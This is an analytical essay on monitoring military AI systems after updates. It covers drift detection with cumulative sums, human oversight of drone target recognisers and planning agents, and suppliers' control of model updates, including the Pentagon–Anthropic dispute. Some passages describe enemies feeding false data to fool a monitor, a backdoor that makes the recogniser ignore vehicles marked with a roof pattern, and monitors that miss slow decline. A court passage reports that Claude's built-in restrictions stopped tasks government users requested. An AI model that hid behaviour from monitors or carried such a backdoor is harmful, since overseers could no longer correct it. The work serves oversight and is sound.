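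Confidence scores are just as quick to collect, but they can stay high when accuracy is poor, as in the Air Force's targeting test. They become more useful when the army compares them with outcomes. If the recogniser is 90% confident in each of 100 marks, about 90 should be right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) turns this comparison into a control chart for image classifiers. The chart requires confirmed outcomes but no access to the inside of the model, so an army could use it on a supplier's closed product. It can reveal that a new subtype of vehicle has appeared, though slowly if the subtype is rare.

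Analysts' corrections arrive quickly too, but their number depends on both the analysts and the model. Suppose the error rate is 5% and analysts catch 60% of the errors, which gives three corrections per 100 vehicles. If the error rate then doubles and the tired analysts catch only 30%, they still make three corrections per 100 vehicles, so a chart of corrections stays flat. Richard and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in approvals, which become more frequent when a system improves and also when approving becomes routine.

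Confirmed outcomes are cases in which someone later establishes what the vehicle really was. They are the only direct measure of accuracy in the field, but an army at war gets few of them.

Units seldom use safety functions, so they need to test them deliberately. If analysts turn off the marks ten times in a month and the switch works every time, that rules out only failure rates above about 26%. If the crews of all 60 drones try the switch once a day, they complete 840 trials before the next fortnightly version arrives. If none fail, that rules out rates above about 1 in 280. This is weaker than the release test's limit of 1 in 1,000, but the daily trials also cover the radio link and the state of each aircraft.

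### Why true answers are scarce in war

A drone unit learns what a vehicle was only if troops reach it or another aircraft gets a closer look, and most vehicles drive away. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* shows that delays in learning true outcomes can keep a detector that relies on them from catching a drop in performance. With 300 cases a day and immediate outcomes, the detector raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. When outcomes took months or years to arrive, as they often do in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

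The known outcomes are unrepresentative. Troops can inspect vehicles along a captured road but not those hidden in woods behind enemy lines, where the recogniser does worse. Vehicles that neither the model nor an analyst noticed are hardly ever counted.

The army can get better data by giving a second team plenty of time to review a random sample of stored video, with sharper images where possible. These reviewers will make mistakes too. If they mislabel 3% of the vehicles that the recogniser gets right, a recogniser with a true error rate of 5% will appear to have an error rate of nearly 8%. The army therefore has to measure the baseline with the same kind of review, or it will mistake the reviewers' errors for drift.

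Broken links also distort the results. Suppose 12 of the 60 drones are flying where the enemy jams their radios, and the recogniser gets 20% of vehicles wrong there because the enemy is also using camouflage. The other 48 drones have an error rate of 5% and are the only ones that report. The monitoring screen shows 5%, while the true average across the fleet is 8%:

(48 × 5% + 12 × 20%) ÷ 60 = 8%

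Drones should store their results until they can send them, and the monitoring screen should show how many drones have not reported.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that an adversary may deliberately supply false data to a military decision aid, and the same tactic also works on a monitor. If the recogniser gets 4 of 40 confirmed vehicles wrong in a month, its error rate is 10%. An enemy could park old trucks in open fields, where drones film them repeatedly and the recogniser labels them correctly. Adding 40 of these correct results would lower the apparent error rate to 5%. Counting each vehicle only once would limit this effect, as would choosing at random which vehicles to confirm.

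### The cumulative sum

Even with honest data, it takes time to distinguish a real decline from a run of bad luck. A standard tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score of how much better the recent outcomes fit a worsened system than an unchanged one. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule for updating the score after each outcome:

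new score = max(0, old score + ln(p₁ ÷ p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability of that outcome if nothing has changed, p₁ is its probability after the change, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the army wants to know when the recogniser's error rate has risen from 5% to 10%. Each confirmed outcome then changes the score by one of two amounts:

Error: ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = ln 2 ≈ +0.693

Correct result: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −0.054

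One error therefore outweighs about 12 correct results. At the old error rate, 20 outcomes contain one error on average, so the score tends to fall by about 0.33. At the new rate, 20 outcomes contain two on average, so the score tends to rise by about 0.41.

The score never falls below zero, because otherwise a long period of good performance would hide a later decline. Without this limit, the sum would be near −17 after 1,000 outcomes at the old error rate. If the error rate then doubled, the sum would take about 800 more outcomes to return to zero.

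The army raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level, here ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With that level, the average time between false alarms is at least 1,000 outcomes, by a bound given in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). As a first approximation, the time needed to detect a real change is the alarm level divided by the average gain per outcome after the change:

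0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207

6.9 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 330 outcomes

If the unit confirms 40 outcomes a month, the alarm comes after more than eight months. By then the developer has released about 18 new versions, and the fleet of 60 drones, each filming 200 vehicles a day, has made roughly 150,000 extra errors.

The same detector reacts faster to larger changes:

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Confirmed outcomes before an alarm | Time at 40 a month | Versions released |
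|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 40 | 1 month | 2 |
| 20% | about 70 | under 2 months | 4 |
| 10% | about 330 | over 8 months | 18 |
| 9% | about 520 | 13 months | 28 |

A rise to 7% could go unnoticed for years, because at any error rate below about 7.2% the score still tends to fall.

The 9% in the last row is the recogniser's error rate after the move into the woods. If the army used the same method to track the share of vehicles among trees, it would detect the move after about 18 vehicles. It would have to mix results from several flights, since a single pass over a wood would otherwise set off the alarm. Monitoring inputs is therefore well worthwhile, even though it misses some changes.

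A lower alarm level would also speed up detection. The figure of 1,000 outcomes between false alarms is a guaranteed minimum, and for these two error rates the actual average is in the tens of thousands. With an alarm level of about 2.8, the average would be roughly 1,000, and the detector would flag a doubled error rate after about 100 outcomes. Collecting that many outcomes would still take two and a half months, and five new versions would come out in that time. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between faster detection and false alarms with simulated data. With an alarm level of 2, a small change was detected after 60 observations, while a level of 1 would have set off a false alarm long before the change.

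These calculations assume independent outcomes and a known error rate after the change. Real detectors can fall well short of the theory. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how quickly monitors detected that a language model had begun to make things up. The best possible delay in theory was about 1.3 tokens, or fragments of text. The fastest detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens in those they caught.

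### What the delay means for rules

An army could treat the recogniser's accuracy as a critical safety feature, monitor it as the Political Declaration suggests, and still take eight months to notice that errors had doubled. Each version would have only about 18 confirmed outcomes before the next one replaced it. If a version had an error rate of 10%, there would be a 15% chance of seeing no errors at all in those 18 outcomes:

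0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%

The army can't judge individual versions by monitoring at this rate, so monitoring can't replace the test before release. If the army wanted to rely mainly on monitoring, it would have to keep each version in service for at least two and a half months or confirm over five times as many outcomes. It could still use monitoring to catch sudden failures and slow declines that continue from one version to the next. To catch both, it should keep one score that runs across all versions and another that restarts with each release.

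A rule that relies on monitoring should therefore specify how large a decline the army must detect, how quickly it must detect it, and how many confirmed outcomes it needs to do so. An inspector could then compare the required number with the number the unit collects. Without these figures, a unit that confirms no outcomes will have no problems on record.

Civilian organisations haven't settled these questions either. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues listed gaps, barriers and open questions drawn from three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, calls monitoring after deployment crucial to adopting AI with confidence.

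### Agents that change without an update

The army may not know what to count as an error by an AI agent. A planning agent produces a long series of searches, notes and proposals, and people may disagree about whether the final plan was good. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

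In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such promises. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, and agents weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
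|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack are both "reassignments", but only one could be disastrous |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent selects many of its own sources while it works |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and other agents can join after approval |
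| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour under the same version number |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tested parts remain reliable when combined | Separate agents may write sound supply and strike plans that depend on different timetables |
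| A person can supervise the system | The person may have too little time or understanding to intervene |

The assumption about declared changes matters most for monitoring, because armies usually decide when to retest by tracking software releases. Richard and colleagues give the case, set in a group of warships, of a relieving officer who inherits an agent's guesses along with its sightings.

Suppose a radar detects a ship at night and the agent infers from its speed that it is a frigate. The morning officer sees "frigate" on the display and takes it for a sighting. The agent also uses its picture of the situation to decide which sensors to consult next, so it may stop looking for evidence about a ship it has already labelled. By evening, an unchecked guess could be influencing several plans. Nothing would prompt a test, because there was no new release.

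To monitor such an agent, testers need to know how much its behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. Richard and colleagues suggest running the same task many times with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed. If the agent consulted a submarine's sonar in 70 of 100 baseline runs, a later result of 62 would be within normal variation, but 40 would not. Monitors can apply the same idea to live work by tracking which tools the agent uses and in what order.

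The comparison has to include a fixed baseline. Some monitors keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, and Richard and colleagues warn that such a monitor can miss a slow decline because the decline becomes part of the baseline.

Once testers have confirmed a real change, they have to find its cause. Logs show which memories and tools the agent used before its behaviour changed, but not which of them was responsible. Testers can replay a recorded run, giving the agent the stored responses instead of live ones, and change one item at a time. In the warship example, they could remove the note about the frigate and see whether the agent starts consulting the sonar again. They could also compare the results with those of an agent without memory. This method works best if the agent recorded the origin of each note when writing it, which Richard and colleagues say systems rarely do.

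Testers must then judge whether the change was a fault. An agent may change its priorities because new intelligence justifies the change or because the agent has misread the commander's intent, and the resulting orders can look identical. No standard measure distinguishes the two cases, so someone who knows the commander's intent has to examine the agent's reasons for the change.

To correct a fault, the unit has to find everything that depended on it. If a ship recorded as a frigate turns out to be a tanker, the unit has to decide which record is authoritative and correct every summary, note and draft plan that repeats the mistake before anyone acts on it. It also needs to set a new baseline without discarding all the system's useful memory.

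One way to check the effect of accumulated memory is to keep a frozen copy of the agent with the model, settings and starting memory that officials approved. Testers periodically give both agents the same sample of live inputs and compare the results. A growing difference suggests that memory is changing the fielded agent's behaviour. The comparison is less useful when the enemy adopts a new tactic, because both agents may fail in the same way.

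The study is a literature review with interviews and did not include tests of any fielded system. Interviewees were chosen through personal contacts, and the study had no access to classified programmes, which may have solved some of these problems. Its findings on how agents affect testing are mostly inferred from how agents work, and many of the proposed remedies come from preprints and have not been tried in military command. The assumption about human supervision also goes largely unassessed. The study therefore cannot show how often memory causes serious mistakes, or whether a frozen twin would catch them in time.

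### Evidence with an expiry date and an owner

Where testers can't produce enough evidence, Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty through defined expiry conditions and assigned ownership. Fielding then becomes a decision that officials keep renewing. For example, the army could attach these conditions to its evidence:

| Evidence | Expires | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the open and among trees | At the next release, after six months, or when the mix of terrain leaves the tested range | Head of the test team |
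| Working switch for turning off the marks | After any software or hardware change, or a week without a trial | Unit commander |
| A planning agent's measured behaviour | After a set number of watches, or when it differs from its frozen twin by more than an agreed amount | Chief of the planning staff |

Expiry dates are especially useful in war because they still work when no data on outcomes arrives. A monitor with no data raises no alarm, and a busy unit may take that as a sign that the system is working well. An expiry date requires the owner to obtain new evidence, restrict the system's use or formally accept the risk.

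An expiry date set in peacetime could fall in the middle of a battle and remove a useful system. The owner should therefore be able to extend the date, but only for a short fixed period and with written reasons. A second extension should need approval from someone more senior who doesn't depend on the system for current operations.

Nobody has established how long such evidence stays valid. Richard and colleagues call calibration a primary unresolved issue. By calibration they mean deciding how much change, and what kind, should lead to revalidation, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal. The six-month period above is a guess. An army could start with short periods and lengthen them if repeated tests kept giving the same results.

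### What an alarm should trigger

*Update Opacity* lists investigating, retraining and reverting to an earlier version as possible responses to drift. Before choosing among them, the unit should limit the possible harm. For the recogniser, the duty officer could turn off the marks in the affected area or require a second analyst to check them. The testers can then run version 1 and the current version on the same recent footage.

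| What the testers find | What the army should do |
|---|---|
| A broken camera, missing reports or wrongly confirmed outcomes | Repair the data and recalculate the score before lifting the limits |
| Only the current version has become worse | Return to the last good version and its cut-off |
| Both versions do worse than at approval | Keep the marks off in those conditions until a retrained version passes its tests |
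| The enemy is using familiar vehicles for a new purpose | Warn analysts and commanders, and review which labels they can still rely on |
| An agent behaves differently with the same model | Isolate its recent memory and trace what it passed on |

After an alarm, the unit should also review earlier results. The last time the cumulative score was zero is a rough estimate of when the decline began. If that was in March and the alarm came in November, analysts should recheck any marks made since March that still influence a target list or a map. They can't review millions of vehicles, so they should start with marks that someone may soon use in an attack.

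Retraining needs particular care because the recogniser influences the data it later learns from. If analysts save mainly the clips where it marked something, the vehicles it missed will be rare in the next training set, and the next version may miss them too. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* warns that such feedback loops can amplify a system's biases. The developer should therefore add to the training set randomly chosen footage that people have searched without seeing the recogniser's marks.

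All of this takes staff. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that workforce cuts in 2025 had reduced the Pentagon test office's capacity for oversight and left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. An army with 40 systems, each with ten monitors that give one false alarm every 25 months, would have 192 false alarms a year to investigate:

40 × 10 × 12 ÷ 25 = 192

Units should therefore check the data and links themselves first, and call in the central test office if a decline is real or they can't explain it.

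## Keeping people in control when the system's behaviour changes

When an alarm sounds, the army relies on analysts to reject wrong marks and on a duty officer to turn the marks off if necessary. Both need to know where the current version tends to fail. An update can make that knowledge outdated even if it makes the model more accurate.

### Three standards of human control

American policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The ICRC and many campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control". "Appropriate human oversight" is the loosest of the three phrases and also fits systems that only advise people, such as the recogniser. None of them is yet a treaty rule for weapons, and none refers to updates. A sensible reading would still give people new duties after each one:

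| Standard | Operator's duty after an update | Commander's duty after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Know enough about the new version to judge when to rely on it | Decide whether the existing rules for its use still make sense |
| Meaningful human control | Be able to foresee what the new version will do, and intervene | Check that limits on targets, area and time still contain its effects |
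| Appropriate human oversight | Notice and report changed behaviour | Provide enough people and time for checking, and give someone the authority to stop the system |

An inspector could not measure any of these duties unless they were defined further. A unit can call its oversight appropriate whether its analysts have 90 seconds or 36 to check each mark. The vagueness is partly deliberate. Tan cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations saying that the right level of judgment depends on the environment where a weapon operates. That is a good reason not to set one number for every weapon, but an army can still set one for a particular system.

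Vague wording also leads people to assume a rule that doesn't exist. In 2021 an American colonel working on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that there was no such requirement.

Richard and colleagues offer a more practical starting point. They conclude from research on supervision that operators need a working understanding of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and the limits of its performance. Operators also need the authority and enough time to intervene. An army can test whether operators have each of these.

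### How an update makes experience misleading

People learn a system's weak points by using it. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a machine translation experiment in which participants gradually got better at spotting the errors that mattered and at asking for a new translation only when they needed one.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, describes the problem with updates. In its example, a doctor uses a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues to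 trust its predictions for them.

To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also have the right answer computed, which earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average:

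0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

Workers could therefore make money only by learning when Marvin failed. For instance, it might be wrong about every blue square. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. In one group, the updated Marvin failed only in some of the cases where it had failed before, for instance only on small blue squares, and the workers' scores improved. In another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These workers scored lower than workers whose Marvin received no update, because they had to learn its failures again.

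Analysts would probably take longer to relearn than the workers in the game did. Marvin's failures followed a simple rule and the workers saw the result of every round, whereas a drone unit rarely finds out what a vehicle was. But an analyst can look at the video and see that a "truck" is a hut, while the workers had no way to judge the objects by eye.

### A better model and a worse team

Suppose the old version of the recogniser labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the new version 960. Of the new version's 40 errors, 30 are on images that the old version got right. Engineers call these negative flips, a term that Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, trace through earlier research on model updates. Of the 950 answers that analysts had good reason to trust, 920 are still right:

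950 − 30 = 920

Bansal and colleagues call this proportion, here 97%, the compatibility score. It sounds high, but the effect on the team depends on where analysts look. Suppose they catch 80% of errors in the kinds of scene where they have learned to expect them, and 10% elsewhere. If all 50 of the old version's errors were in familiar trouble spots, 10 got past the analysts. With the new version, the number is:

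10 × 20% + 30 × 90% = 29

The updated model makes fewer errors, but the analysts miss nearly three times as many as they did before the update. Once they have learned where the new version fails, they miss 8, which is fewer than with the old version.

An updated model can often get cases wrong that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. The extra data improved all the classifiers, but one of the hospital classifiers was right on only 40% of the cases that its predecessor had got right.

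### Whether people notice that something has changed

Recent experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when a system's behaviour gets worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a program that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that updates could make the program worse.

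When an update made the system worse overall, participants who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42% of the time. Those who saw a board where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 73% of the time. The participants were members of the public playing a game, but drone analysts are in a similar position if developers use their corrections for retraining. They may expect an update based on their own advice to improve the system.

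Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, changed the reliability of an automated assistant in steps, from 50% to 100% for some of their 80 participants and from 100% to 50% for the rest. Although participants learned the right answer after every trial, those who started with a reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, and trust in both groups changed little as reliability changed. If an army introduces its best-tested version first, operators may therefore keep trusting the system after its performance declines.

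A driving study, *How Can I Trust You?*, found the opposite pattern. Drivers trusted and used the automation less as soon as it failed, then more again as it resumed working reliably. The results may differ because a failure of driving automation is obvious, while a slow change in an assistant's accuracy is easy to overlook. A recogniser that starts to mislabel lorries is closer to the second case. Scarce feedback makes the problem worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin showing that people who get little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on an AI too much or too little.

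### Over-reliance and distrust among soldiers

The military evidence is more mixed than warnings about automation bias suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

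Cadets changed their answers less often than the public. They did so in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public's rates were nearly the same for both descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but did not test this, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, before chatbots became common.

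The cadets' caution is encouraging, but it depended on a description that was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If an army tells its crews that the recogniser is "extensively tested" but is referring to version 1, they may trust version 27 too much.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, and that explaining the advice reduced this aversion. Distrust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

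These experiments measured careful choices about a few scenarios. An analyst who checks 100 marks an hour has less reason to pause over each one, and Richard and colleagues note that people pay less attention to monitoring as a system becomes more reliable in routine use. Working in a group may not help. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* reports that when automated prompts were wrong, flight crews who received them made the wrong choice more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less before deciding. An army should expect both problems and measure how its own analysts respond to each new version.

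### Time to step in

Richard and colleagues report that in studies of people supervising remote vehicles, the time available is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. Someone who has been passively watching a screen notices a failure late and must then work out what is happening before acting.

An update can reduce that time while improving accuracy. Suppose an armed drone attacks at 30 metres per second unless its operator stops it, and that it alerts the operator when it labels a target, 900 metres away. That gives the operator 30 seconds. If noticing the alert, checking the picture and sending the stop command take 23 seconds, there are 7 to spare. The next version waits for a sharper view before it labels anything and alerts the operator at 600 metres:

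600 ÷ 30 = 20 seconds

The stop command now arrives three seconds too late. Testing the model's accuracy would show an improvement, and testing the stop command by itself would show no fault.

The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-moment overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and decisions are often irreversible. This is another reason not to rely mainly on the override, but it does not justify removing it, since even an operator who stops only one wrongful attack in five prevents some harm. Commanders have more time to exercise judgment before the launch, when they choose the targets, the area and how long the drone may operate.

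### Preparing people for a new version

The army should give analysts a short release note with each version. Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that the note should show the scenes where the old and new versions differ most, including those where the new one is worse. For the recogniser, the note might contain eight pairs of pictures and a warning that the new version is better among trees but confuses covered lorries with military trucks. It should also list the tests this version has passed. The army shouldn't judge these notes by whether analysts like them, because participants in the grid experiment were about equally satisfied with the more useful and less useful demonstrations.

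Some updates also require practice. Kim's (2024) dissertation on software updates to cars, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, found that trying out a collision-warning system made drivers more confident that they understood it but did not improve their understanding. Experience with a system that helped to control the car did improve it. Hours spent using a new version therefore do not prove that an analyst understands it. Drivers had particular difficulty where the new system contradicted the old one, so training should concentrate on those points.

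Commanders need the same information, because they decide where to use the system and how many people will check it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training for commanders and technical staff as well as operators.

The army then has to test analysts and the model together. Helmer and colleagues warn that many military systems depend on a human to fix the machine's errors, and that testers generally don't check this assumption. For an update, the participants should be analysts who are used to the old version, because newcomers have no habits from it that could mislead them. The test should also include extra negative flips (images the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), since a random set of 200 images would contain only about six.

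Such a test can quantify oversight. In the example with 1,000 images, analysts missed 10 errors before the update. To miss no more than 10 after it, they can miss 2 of the errors in familiar places and 8 of the 30 in new places, so they must catch at least 22 of those 30, or 73%. Correct marks that analysts overrule also count as errors here.

### Stop functions and lost communications

The release test shows whether the switch that turns off the marks works on the new version, but the unit also has to check the steps before and after the switch is used. If the recogniser has already sent 40 marks to a shared map, turning off the marks may leave those 40 in place, and an update that sends marks sooner would leave more. After each update, crews should practise the whole sequence, from noticing a fault to removing the marks it produced, without knowing when the fault will appear. Commanders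 should not penalise an analyst who stops the system in good faith and turns out to be wrong, since a penalty would make others hesitate to stop it.

A stop command is useless if it can't reach the system. Tan describes several drones that can keep operating without a radio link. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight and strike after losing the signal. Some versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact.

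The army has to decide before launch what a drone will do if the link fails. The safest rule for an armed drone is to break off the attack, but an enemy could then defeat every attack by jamming the link. A less strict rule would let the drone continue for a limited time against a target its operator had already chosen. The limit should be short because the scene can change quickly. A bus travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, and without the link, the operator can't call off the attack if the bus drives up to the target.

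Each update can change what a lost-link rule such as "continue against the chosen target" means in practice. The rule becomes more dangerous if the new version is more likely to lose track of a tank behind smoke and lock on to a nearby lorry. Testers should cut the link at different stages of a simulated attack for every new version. The unit also needs to know which version each drone is running, because a drone that was out of contact during an update may return with the old one, and the new release note would then mislead the drone's operator.

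### Whether crews can keep up

One objection is that constantly retraining crews defeats the purpose of fast updates. A two-hour session for each of 26 versions would take each analyst 52 hours a year, and an urgent correction might have to wait until everyone had attended.

Skipping the training has a cost too, because analysts then learn by missing errors. In the example, 29 errors per 1,000 images get through until analysts have relearned the model's weak points, and 8 afterwards, compared with 10 under the old version. If the change happens all at once, the update pays off only if relearning takes up less than about a tenth of the version's time in service:

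(10 − 8) ÷ (29 − 8) ≈ 9.5%

That is about 32 hours for a version that lasts two weeks, and more than eight days for one that lasts 90 days. An army could therefore keep testing a new version every two weeks but give analysts only the ones that bring a large improvement.

Developers can also make updates easier to learn. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

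new loss = usual loss + λ × dissonance

The usual loss function penalises all errors. Dissonance adds a penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In tests, developers could often gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but larger gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

Suppose this method produces a version that gets 955 images right instead of 960, but has only 5 negative flips instead of 30. Analysts miss 12 or 13 of its errors at first, and 9 once they have adjusted. This version is worth fielding if they adjust within four days of a two-week cycle, so it may be the better choice for a unit that updates often, despite its lower score.

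Most updates of this kind would need only a release note and a few minutes of practice. The army can keep longer training sessions for versions with many negative flips, a new vehicle type or a different display. When an urgent correction can't wait for training, a second analyst could check the marks in the affected scenes until the crew has practised. The army should time how long its own analysts take to relearn, because neither the game with Marvin nor the grid experiment can show how long this takes for people watching drone video in a war.

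## Controlling suppliers' updates and letting others check them

An army can test an update only if it knows one has arrived. If a developer delivers the recogniser as a file for the army to install, the developer can't alter the copy on the drones. But if the drones send their video to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can replace the model at any time. A contractor that assembles the whole system may also be able to change the software around the model, such as the display cut-off.

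An army that can refuse a supplier's updates still needs the training data, the training software and the legal right to alter the model before it can make its own. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon must obtain intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade its AI systems. Without such rights, an army that falls out with its developer may be left with a recogniser that nobody can correct.

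### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy on 9 January in a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this term can't forbid a use that the law allows.

Hegseth also told the department's AI office to arrange deliveries so that units could have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The deadline would apply to a commercial language model that a planning staff uses, but not to the recogniser, which has no public release. Testing, security checks and installation all have to fit into the 30 days. If the checks and installation take 20 days, testers have 10 left, and they may have to test a rival company's new model in the same period.

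The memo mentions "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". Hegseth more likely meant that testing is itself a blocker, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but he could have meant obstacles to testing. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive its rules on testing changed weapons, although the memo doesn't mention the directive.

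Hegseth's reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a program that drafts supply requests, but for a system that helps choose targets, whether it is true depends on how much worse the new version might be, which the department can't know before testing it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions on military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written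 for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful operations. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic refused his terms, he designated it a supply chain risk.

The dispute was partly about what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. In early March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector replied in a court declaration that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. To change Claude, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. This evidence came from an interested party, but the government didn't rebut it and relied on part of it. By 24 March, Michael was discussing only the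 risk from updates, and the government later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" version.

Poisoning is a real danger, and ordinary tests are poor at finding it. Suppose someone at the developer trains the recogniser to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. If one vehicle in 100,000 has the pattern, a test on 2,000 vehicles has only about a 2% chance of including one:

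1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the Pentagon had not explained in its records why testing each new model would not be enough. On 27 August it ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no articulable basis to expect sabotage.

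On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different, broader law, by two votes to one. In response to the argument that Anthropic had no "kill switch", the majority wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They held that the law covers a supplier that manipulates a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly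 enforces its terms.

If the department holds the model file, it can decline a version it distrusts and keep the old one for as long as the old one is good enough. It will still need new versions, as the majority says.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

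Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In early March it gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline had passed by 11 September, when Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete for classified work. Switching to another company's model is a bigger change than an ordinary update, so each system that used Claude needs retesting with the replacement model.

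### The rule against unapproved changes

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 applies to all suppliers. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of AI that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

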